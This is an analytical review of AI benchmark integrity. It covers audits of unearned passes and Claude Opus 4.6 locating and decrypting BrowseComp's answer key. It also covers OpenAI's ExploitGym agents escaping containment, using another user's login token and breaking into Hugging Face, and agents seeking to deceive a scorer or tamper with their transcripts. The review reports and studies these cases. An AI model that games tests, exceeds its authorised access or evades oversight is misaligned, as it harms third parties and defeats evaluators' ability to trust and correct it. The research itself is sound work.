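Luo and colleagues call an unearned pass a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect its grade. In one run that met this standard, an agent asked for the exact text of a test file on a public website and then copied it. In another, the agent claimed that a web page confirmed its answer when the page had returned only an introductory sentence. The researchers did not count this unearned pass as a violation because they had too little evidence that the agent was exploiting the scorer.

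Human auditors can disagree about such cases. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed in 34 of them on whether the pass was earned. They would often have agreed by chance, because one label was much more common than the other. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. One of them was consistently harsher. There were three labels in all, and in the 31 runs where both researchers chose the same one, the automated audit chose it too.

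Other audits have found that language models miss some cases. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge overlooked some suspicious commands in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for them. A person resolved the remaining disagreements. When the audit by Shao and colleagues was checked against 53 hand-labelled runs, 94% of the cases it flagged were real, but it found only 76% of the real cases. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they received the intended solution, because they could see where the agent had departed from it. They also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote vague or overly broad rules in the agents' instructions.

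The audit by Luo and colleagues found violations in 24% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that Claude Fable 5 passed, on the same 49 tasks. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The audit counted a task if any passing attempt on it was a violation. Most violations involved the project's version history, which contained the fix.

If a model stops copying a fix, it may fail the task, and the task then drops out of a count of passes. Luo and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5 had violations on 67% of these, so the fall to 11% is mostly a real drop in violations. But they didn't make sure that every model had the same access to version histories and the internet, so the newer models may have behaved better or just had fewer chances to break the rules.

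### Correcting the score

Luo and colleagues call the share of passes that are unearned the integrity gap. Suppose an agent passes 60 of GazetteQA's 100 questions, and an audit finds that it copied the answer in 12 cases. The integrity gap is 12/60, or 20%. There are several ways to correct the score of 60%:

| Treatment of the 12 unearned passes | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48/100 | 48% |
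| Leave those questions out | 48/88 | 54.5% |
| Run them again without access to the answers (5 pass) | 53/100 | 53% |

Counting the passes as failures assumes that the agent could not have answered any of those questions honestly, which was clearly wrong for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. Leaving the questions out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is probably too generous if agents look for answers mainly when a question is hard. CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. With automatic failure, a model can't raise its score by ignoring the rules.

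Running the questions again is more work but needs neither assumption. Shao and colleagues define the inflation of a score as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Here G is 0.60 − 0.53, or 0.07. On a subset of FrontierScience, runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, so G is 0.447.

The audit also makes mistakes. If GazetteQA's audit were as accurate as that of Shao and colleagues, about 11 of its 12 findings would be real (12 × 0.94), and the audit would have caught 76% of all unearned passes. There would then be about 15 unearned passes, and counting them all as failures would give a score of 45% instead of 48%.

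Before rerunning a task, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut, and it is easy to block only the path the agent took. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the path used in a recorded run and confirmed that the same actions no longer worked. But another copy of the protected material was still on the machine, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore test each repair with new attempts and audit any passes as before.

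Rerunning a task also shows whether an agent can still solve it honestly. On a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, three models had passed by finding a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After Luo and colleagues cut off internet access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

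## Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark with 1,266 questions, after finding that the model, working as a team of agents, had reached 11 of its correct answers in unintended ways. In nine cases, the model came across an answer that had leaked onto the web. In the other two, it worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and decrypted it. Anthropic says it had never seen a model do this before.

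### The published key

BrowseComp questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's makers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's research agent could solve the questions.

OpenAI encrypted the questions and answers and put them in a public file. The key and the decryption code are public too, so that other researchers can run the test. The encryption keeps the answers out of ordinary search results, but anyone who knows about the file and can run a short program can read them.

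Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a team made up of copies of Opus 4.6. One copy, the orchestrator, has no tools and can only start other copies, called sub-agents. The sub-agents search the web, open pages and run code, and each can take in 200,000 tokens at a time.

### From a failed search to the answer key

In one of the two cases, the model first used about 30 million tokens on ordinary research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It searched dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself.

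The question's "extremely specific nature" made Opus suspect that someone had contrived it for an exam or benchmark. It wrote, "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset". GAIA is a test of general AI assistants. Opus also considered that this might be "an unanswerable question", meant to test whether an AI would admit it could not find the answer.

Both guesses were wrong. The model correctly believed it was being tested, but it was mistaken about what the test measured and had not recognised the benchmark. It then went through other benchmarks it knew of. It checked 122 of GAIA's 165 public validation questions, did not find its own, and moved on. This did not rule GAIA out, because the model had not checked the other 43 questions or GAIA's separate test set.

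Opus eventually concluded that the test was BrowseComp and sent sub-agents to find the benchmark and learn how its encryption worked. They found the method and the key in public code, and Opus wrote its own decryption program. The web tool could not read the encrypted file's format, so Opus found a copy in a readable format on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

BrowseComp's file contains both the questions and the answers, so a model that finds the question it was given there no longer has to infer from the question's style which benchmark it comes from.

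In the first case, Opus then searched the web for sources that supported the decrypted answer. In the second, it submitted the answer without checking it. Checking makes a wrong answer less likely, but the pass is still unearned. BrowseComp's questions were written so that their answers are easy to confirm once found, and Opus had skipped the difficult part, finding the answer, by taking it from the key.

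Anthropic calls this the first documented case of a model working backwards to identify its own evaluation without prior knowledge of the specific benchmark. "Without prior knowledge" must mean that nobody had told the model which test it was taking. BrowseComp came out in April 2025, and Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, so the model may well have read about it. The model evidently remembered some benchmarks, since it suggested GAIA.

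### What the percentages count

One run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median of just over one million. If this was also the run with 30 million tokens of ordinary research, Opus used about three quarters of its tokens on the question before it turned to the benchmark.

Opus tried the same strategy on 16 other problems and failed. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

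| What happened | Problems | Share of 1,266 |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents: correct answer from an ordinary leak | 9 | 0.71% |
| Several agents: benchmark recognised and key decrypted | 2 | 0.16% |
| Several agents: all unintended solutions | 11 | 0.87% |
| Failed attempts to find or use the key | 16 | 1.26% |
| All attempts to find or use the key | 18 | 1.42% |
| One agent: all unintended solutions | 3 | 0.24% |

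Opus recognised the benchmark and obtained the answer from its key on 2 of 1,266 problems, or 0.16%. Some accounts confuse the counts and give 0.87%, which is 11 out of 1,266 and includes the nine ordinary leaks but not the 16 failed attempts. The Decoder discusses the 18 attempts and then gives 0.87% as the rate of "such cases" with several agents. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) also presents 0.87% as the rate of this unconventional way of solving problems.

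The team of agents had 3.7 times as many unintended solutions as the single agent (11 compared with 3). The difference is plausible, because a team that runs more searches has more chances to come across a leak. But with only 14 such solutions in all, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time even if both set-ups were equally prone to them.

### Why the score hardly changed

Anthropic added the leaks to its list of blocked sources and reran the 11 affected problems. Opus got eight of them right, which lowered its multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%, or from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096.

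For the single-agent score, Anthropic instead marked all three unintended solutions as wrong without running the problems again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both scores fell by three questions, or 0.24 percentage points. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 unintended multi-agent solutions as wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%, and its lead over the single-agent score would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

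The rerun is a fairer estimate of what the model can do without the leaks. But it does not prove that Opus solved the eight problems by research, because the model may have found leaks that the list did not cover or remembered the answers. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions in a single reply without access to the web or local files. A group of open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged only 1.5%.

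Two models can also reach similar scores while relying on memory to very different degrees. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with search and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. Without search, MiniMax scored 44.5% and DeepSeek scored 20.4%. Removing leaked answers from a score does not remove this difference.

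How much a score falls when an evaluator blocks the leaks depends on two things:

fall in score = share of runs affected × fall in accuracy on those runs

For Opus, 0.87% of the problems were affected. Its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 73% (8 of 11), a 27-point drop that lowers its overall score by about 0.24 points.

Pang and colleagues measured the same quantities for five other models on BrowseComp. They used a text search to flag visits and queries aimed at benchmark material, then had a language model check whether the returned page matched the question. They ran each model with and without measures to block such material.

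| Model | Runs affected | Accuracy on those runs, unblocked | Same, blocked | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

Apodex-mini had more affected runs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less accuracy overall, since it could answer most of the same questions anyway. Agents-A1 lost the most because it had the highest share of affected runs and the largest fall in accuracy on them.

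These shares are not directly comparable with Opus's 0.87%. Anthropic counted only correct answers and was already blocking a list of sources, whereas Pang and colleagues also counted runs that ended in a wrong answer.

Some agents in their transcripts recognised a benchmark. One wrote that its question was probably from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, found a dataset record containing the answer and gave that answer. But it had already found the same answer in independent sources, so the leak may not have changed its response.

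Another agent decided that its question came from DeepHalluBench, a different benchmark. It looked for that benchmark's data file and found the question there, with an answer.

### Traces that agents leave for one another

Agents cause some of the leaks. Anthropic describes shopping sites that automatically create a page for whatever a visitor searches for, even if they don't sell it. When an agent searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, the site may publish a page based on those words. Search engines can index the page, and a later agent with the same question may find it.

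Suppose an agent working on the ferry question searches an online shop for "ferry captain cornet pamphlet harbour wall". The shop has no such item but creates a page with that title. The next agent to find the page learns nothing about the captain, but has a strong clue that somebody has already searched for the same odd combination of facts. If the first agent included a guessed name in its query, the second could also pick up that guess, right or wrong.

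Researchers leave more informative traces when they publish records of their agents' work. One agent in the study by Pang and colleagues opened evaluation logs on Hugging Face and found another system's answer to the question it was working on, and a note on whether that answer was correct. A second agent read a GitHub file recording another model's complete run. Such a file can contain the model's searches, evidence and reasoning as well as its answer. Publishing these records lets other people check a result, but it also makes it easier for agents to pass the benchmark without working out the answers themselves.

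Papers and online discussions can also reveal answers. Two agents found correct answers in research papers that used BrowseComp questions as examples. Another found a GitHub discussion in which someone had corrected the spelling of an answer in BrowseComp's key. The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the scorer marked its final answer wrong. The transcript doesn't show why.

People can also reconstruct agents' tasks from public traces. *Incident Investigations*, Transluce's collection of reports on what AI agents do on the public internet, includes a volunteer's October 2026 post about searches of five historical newspaper archives made through a service called urlquery. The volunteer inferred a possible new task for agents but could not identify the model or its operator.

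These traces build up as long as agents take tests on the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations by October 2026. The company had found that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

### Codebreaking, cheating or ordinary research

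Anthropic does not regard the two BrowseComp cases as an alignment failure, because it had asked the model to find answers and had not restricted how it could search. It does acknowledge concern about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially a long and expensive one. It also urges researchers to treat evaluation integrity as a continuing contest with the model rather than something they settle when they design a test.

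*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects to the word "decrypted". OpenAI had published the key in the same file as the encrypted answers, so the model did not have to break the encryption. The post argues that the encryption was only obfuscation, and that Anthropic's account was disinformation that made both the benchmark's protection and the model's achievement sound more impressive than they were.

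The objection is right about the codebreaking, since using a published method with a published key takes some programming skill but no cryptanalysis. "Disinformation" is too strong, however, because Anthropic reported that the model had found the method in public code. It is more notable that Opus identified the right benchmark from an unlabeled question and then found a copy of the file it could read. flyingpenguin also considers the detour to Hugging Face the interesting part.

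The same critic notes that other obstacles did stop the model. Login requirements, which are real access controls, blocked six attempts. Unreadable file types stopped three more, but they were only an inconvenience, and in the successful case Opus got around that problem by finding another copy.

The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), calls the behaviour a misuse of the system. "Misuse" is an odd description, because Anthropic was running an ordinary evaluation and nobody had asked the model to find the key. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated and says it should not be taken as the OECD's official view.

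A stronger criticism is that Opus knew it was bypassing the task. It had concluded that its question came from BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, so it had good reason to think that it was meant to do the research. A model that takes the ferry question for an ordinary request has no reason to avoid a file that contains the answer.

Taking the answer from the key looks like cheating by CheatBench's standard, which requires a clear expectation of honest work but not an explicit ban. This weakens Anthropic's defence that it had set no restrictions.

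It is less clear that Opus 4.6 saw it that way. In the passages that The Decoder quotes, the model never says that using the key would be dishonest or against the rules. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein design and right after that opened the file. The evidence establishes that Opus 4.6 believed it was taking a test and deliberately looked for the answers, but not that it believed this was forbidden.

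### What two successes and eighteen attempts can establish

Either success alone proves that Opus 4.6 could go through all five steps, from suspecting a test to acting on the location of its answers, without anyone naming the benchmark. Both successes depended on a publicly available key, a readable copy of the data, tools for running code and a very large token budget, so they provide little evidence about benchmarks whose answers are not online.

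Two cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If we treat the problems as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.6% of problems. Opus succeeded in 2 of its 18 attempts, or 11%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

The 18 attempts are better evidence of a tendency. They make up 1.4% of the problems, with an interval from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic stresses that the model arrived at the same strategy independently in these runs, so a single freak event is an unlikely explanation. But every run used the same model and set-up, and the web it searched may already have contained traces of earlier agents. The attempts therefore establish a pattern only for Opus 4.6 under these conditions. Evidence that other models also look for benchmark material comes from separate work, such as the audit by Pang and colleagues.

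The 1.4% also doesn't measure how often Opus recognised that it was being tested. When Li and colleagues showed the model transcripts from BrowseComp and asked whether each was an evaluation, it said yes every time, so suspecting a test was evidently not enough to make it look for the answer key.

In the run with 30 million tokens of ordinary research, Opus searched for the key after a long series of failures. But failure alone did not always prompt a search. Opus answered 170 benchmark questions wrong, so even if all 16 unsuccessful attempts to find the key are among them, it failed about 150 other questions without a recorded attempt.

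A model that finds answers faster may reach such a dead end less often. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of results for a later Anthropic model, reports that the model scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, almost the same as Opus 4.6, while using 4.9 times fewer tokens per task.

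## The ExploitGym evaluations and the search of Hugging Face

On 13 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training lacked a protein database file it needed for its task. It searched the web for the file's name, its contents and related source code, and found nothing. It then reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched that site using another user's login token.

OpenAI described this episode in its August technical report on a much larger incident in July. The agent guessed where the exercise came from, then used that guess to decide where the file might be. OpenAI did not report whether the file was there. The agent was looking for material it needed to do the task, not for the answer.

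On 26 May, agents in a separate project requested one particular file from two Hugging Face datasets, one of them published by OpenAI. They also asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July incident, but its agents were evidently already looking for test material on Hugging Face.

### The benchmark and the incident

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. As proof, it submits a flag that it should be able to reach only through such an attack.

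Under the paper's rules, a model must capture the flag by using the flaw named in the task. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used that flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because it had obtained the other 90 in unintended ways.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so it switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and relied on a closed test network to contain the agents.

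The best outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. By their count, about 700 agents that had escaped the test environment took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems and obtaining private data.

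### How good the guess was

In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions for ExploitGym. Nobody had told them to look there.

The guess was at least partly right. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer assets the agents had accessed were ExploitGym and CyberGym challenge solutions "stored in five datasets". CyberGym is a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Hugging Face has since revised its description of the datasets, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

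It was also an easy guess, because Hugging Face is the usual host for benchmark data. An agent that knew nothing about who made the ferry question could guess that GazetteQA's answers were there too. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence of how well they could find the files of a benchmark with a less obvious host.

Some of the agents also found evidence that Hugging Face held something relevant. On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset on the site with records of another model, GLM-5, working on CyberGym. It could see that the dataset existed but could not open it. Wijk and colleagues trace the agents' search for Hugging Face logins to this discovery. OpenAI's agents had already tried to fetch test material from the site on 8 July, but at that point they were guessing that it was there.

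The agents were supposed to be isolated, but many found a way to share information, and most of those that took part in the intrusion joined after others had started it. The number that attacked Hugging Face, 700, therefore shows how far the plan spread, not how often a model works out where its test is stored. In the BrowseComp runs, by contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 arrived at the same strategy independently in 18 cases.

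The agents also had several different ideas about what they might find:

| What agents hoped to find at Hugging Face | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Solutions to tasks | Hugging Face reported that challenge solutions were among the data accessed |
| Records of other models' runs | A restricted dataset of GLM-5's CyberGym runs existed, but one agent noted that a search of the GLM-5 material for its exact task had found nothing |
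| The scorer or details of how it worked | The agents found little of use, which contributed to their loss of interest |
| The programs they had to attack | Agents assigned to look for a connection found no evidence of one |

The first two ideas were reasonable. Wijk and colleagues could not tell why some agents believed that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to attack. So an agent that correctly believes a site has files from its benchmark can still be wrong to think the site is connected to the test it is taking.

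Even the right files might not have helped the agents much, because many of the tasks may have had no answer to find. Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a working attack for every task, because such attacks are hard to write. They point out that this also limits contamination, since complete solutions are not widely available.

### Tasks with no solution

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve as set. A flaw may let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it, and it is not always easy to tell in advance which flaws are like this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports a consistent estimate, which the creators gave by email, that 60 to 70% are solvable in the benchmark's standard configuration.

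OpenAI has a lower figure. Across many attempts, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The creators' estimate of 30 to 40% would mean about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, so models must have produced correct answers to some tasks the creators consider impossible. This could happen because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check which flaw an agent had used, so a model could get a correct flag through a different flaw even if the one named in the task was useless. The creators' estimate could also be too high.

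These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If the discussions had covered solved and unsolved tasks equally, the figure would have been 22%. We can compare the two groups by dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by its size:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This fits the explanation of Wijk and colleagues, who found that agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after being given an impossible task by mistake. One agent concluded that the named flaw could not lead to the flag and then asked other agents for ideas.

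An agent can give up on an impossible task instead of cheating. In the experiments by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable. Stopping is the right response when a task has no solution, though it lowers the model's score if the flaw was exploitable. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised activity.

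The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass, but whether they attacked outside systems also depended heavily on the instructions and software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily models break into outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the system prompt and harness of its coding agent Codex instead of the simpler prompts it uses for research models.

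### The judge that OpenAI did not use

Within hours of starting to share information, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They could have submitted these flags and received many unearned passes.

The agents held back because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge, and concluded that the judge would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. But Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI had not included a judge in its version of the benchmark.

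This false belief led agents to warn newcomers not to look at the worked-out flag for their own task, because they expected the judge to search the transcript for the first place where the flag appeared. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned". The belief then led many agents to try to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to get it to accept a flag they had not earned. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions.

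An agent that believed the task instructions and the paper had reason to expect a judge. The instructions for each task told it to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The paper explained how such a rule could be enforced.

The agents' evaluation-objective awareness was accurate, since they correctly believed that ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. They were wrong about the scorer because they knew how the published benchmark worked and assumed that OpenAI ran it the same way. Evaluators often change a benchmark's harness or scoring, so a model that knows which benchmark it is taking can form false beliefs about the test as well as true ones.

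Detailed knowledge of the benchmark led these agents to spend days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and it did not help them pass. An agent that had never heard of ExploitGym might have submitted the flag and stopped there, though the warning in the instructions alone might have made it hesitate.

Many of the models worried about the judge reading the actions in their transcripts, but not about it reading their chain of thought, where they discussed their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the models may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

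### Solutions or the scorer

The early accounts described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The software developer Willison (2026) gave the same account the next day. In its August report, OpenAI still described the agents as trying to find the solutions online, but added that they sometimes tried to deceive the automated grader.

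Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They looked at 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour for new participants, on the morning of 11 July. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and recorded every reason that each agent gave for taking part:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
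| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons were almost equally common, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart from this table. They are easier to distinguish when each agent is assigned a single main motive, which was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of agents and to find solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

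These percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they had found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in this kind of work. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The second category is also ambiguous, because a record of another agent's run might contain a solution or reveal how the scorer had treated that run.

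One agent that played a leading part in the intrusion hoped to "retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", and added that even logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas. This sounds more like a search for a solution than for the scorer. Wijk and colleagues cite this agent as an example of one that had no clear idea how the attack would help.

The 100 agents joined about three days after others had first tried to fetch material from Hugging Face. By then, agents had been discussing the scorer at length, and the newcomers could have picked up an interest in it from them. The first agents to search the site may have been looking mainly for solutions, as OpenAI's account suggests.

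The circumstances still suggest that the scorer mattered more to the agents by the time of the intrusion. They already had a way to obtain their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Stolen answers would have helped them little, whereas information about the scorer could have helped with any task. But the agents were clearly interested in solutions too, and some were mainly interested in them.

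The dispute affects what the agents were trying to locate. An agent looking for solutions has to work out where the answer key is, but these agents often already had what they needed from the key and were looking for the scorer, which was not at Hugging Face as far as anyone has reported. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the most common main motive for the intrusion rested on two mistakes, one about what the scorer checked and the other about where the agents could learn more about it.

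### The sandbox on Modal

Before breaking into Hugging Face, agents also gained access to a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The sandbox was running CyberGym evaluations. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

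According to Dubach, an unknown third party set up the sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, and ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had no part in it. The sandbox had an opening that the official CyberGym software does not provide. Hugging Face corrected its own account of who was responsible on 30 July. Axios's report, which tied the sandbox to CyberGym and called CyberGym the project behind ExploitGym, suggests instead that the agents had found their way to the benchmark's creators.

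The name was therefore good evidence of which benchmark the sandbox was for, but not of who ran it, because anyone can install a public benchmark and keep its name. An agent that concluded from the name "CyberGym" that the benchmark's creators ran the sandbox would have made the same mistake as readers of the early reports.

It is less clear whether the agents sought out the sandbox because of its connection to their test. A source told Axios that an agent had reached it while trying to complete the evaluation, but this would be true of almost anything the agents did that week. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both emphasise a more practical use of the sandbox, as a more convenient way for agents to access the internet. The Modal case is therefore weaker evidence of location inference than the search of Hugging Face, even though the sandbox had the name of a closely related benchmark.

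### Where the agents thought the test ended

A model in a hacking test could attack a real company because it mistakes the company's systems for part of the exercise. Hacking exercises often include invented companies and servers, so the mistake would be understandable. Some of OpenAI's agents considered whether the scorer or the programs they had to attack were connected to Hugging Face.

The agents nevertheless knew they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none. One agent recognised the activity as malicious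 and decided not to take part.

Confusion about where the exercise ended therefore does not explain the incident. The agents were sure about what they were allowed to attack, even though they were unsure where the parts of their test were. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent left its test environment has to look for evidence of both beliefs separately.

Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own cyber evaluations covered 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Those counts do not establish whether its models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Determining that would require examining the models' reasoning and actions when they reached a real system. If they did make that mistake, they needed better information about their targets. Such information would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which already knew Hugging Face was off limits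 and accessed it anyway.

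## Whether knowing the test changes what the model does

Many ExploitGym agents held back flags they had already worked out, and wrote that a judge would reject the flags. If we take their reasoning at face value, a belief about the test changed what they did. The evidence is usually less direct. A new model mentions tests more often than its predecessor and also behaves better in them, but it is hard to tell whether one caused the other.

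Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's most aligned model by the company's own measures when it came out in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". An earlier study, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), found that models that recognised tests more often also tended to do better on safety. This correlation doesn't show that recognising a test caused the safer behaviour, because large models that are good at recognising tests may also be better at working out what a safe answer looks like.

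Comparing transcripts from a single model doesn't solve the problem. A crude scenario may prompt the model to remark that it is being tested and also make the right choice obvious. Transcripts with such remarks would then contain less misconduct even if the remarks had no effect.

### Three kinds of experiment

Suppose the agent working on the ferry question reaches a newspaper archive with a notice that forbids automated downloads. To find out whether believing it is in a test makes the agent more likely to obey the notice, researchers have to change the belief and leave the task alone. They can do this in three ways:

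| Method | What researchers do to the ferry agent | What else this may change |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model | Add "You are being evaluated" to its instructions | The agent may read the sentence as a hint about how to behave |
| Edit its reasoning | Delete "this looks like a test" from its chain of thought and let it continue | The deleted sentence may also have contained a conclusion about what to do |
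| Steer its activations | Push its internal activity away from the pattern associated with tests | The same pattern may be involved in other concepts, such as suspicion |

### Telling the model

The simplest method, telling the model that it is being evaluated, has produced conflicting results. *WARP* reports 4,608 runs by six frontier models acting as web-browsing agents, on four benchmarks of indirect prompt injection. This attack hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. On one benchmark, DoomArena, an explicit cue that this was an evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length that did not mention evaluation had no such effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop.

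Believing that a run is a test may have a larger effect than the cue's average of 10.9 points. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. If they already believed this while browsing, the cue could have changed their belief in fewer than half of the runs, and its effect in those runs would have to exceed 21.8 points (10.9/0.5) to produce that average.

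OpenAI got a different result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with decisions in production (real use) that tested a similar distinction:

gap = success rate in the evaluation − success rate in comparable real use

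This gap was negative for all six models, meaning that the evaluations made the agents look less safe than they were in comparable real use. For some models the difference was large. People usually worry that the gap is positive because models behave better when they think someone is checking.

The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's objective. With only six models, this link could easily have another cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

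Even when the ferry agent knows it is being tested, its behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. It will look for a way around the notice if it decides the notice is an obstacle meant to test its persistence, but it will stop if it decides the test is about respecting restrictions.

An average of no change can also hide large changes in individual runs. Suppose an agent that guesses the right objective does 20 points better than one that has not thought about it, and an agent that guesses wrong does 20 points worse. Telling agents that they are being evaluated would then have this effect:

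change in success = (share guessing right × 20) − (share guessing wrong × 20)

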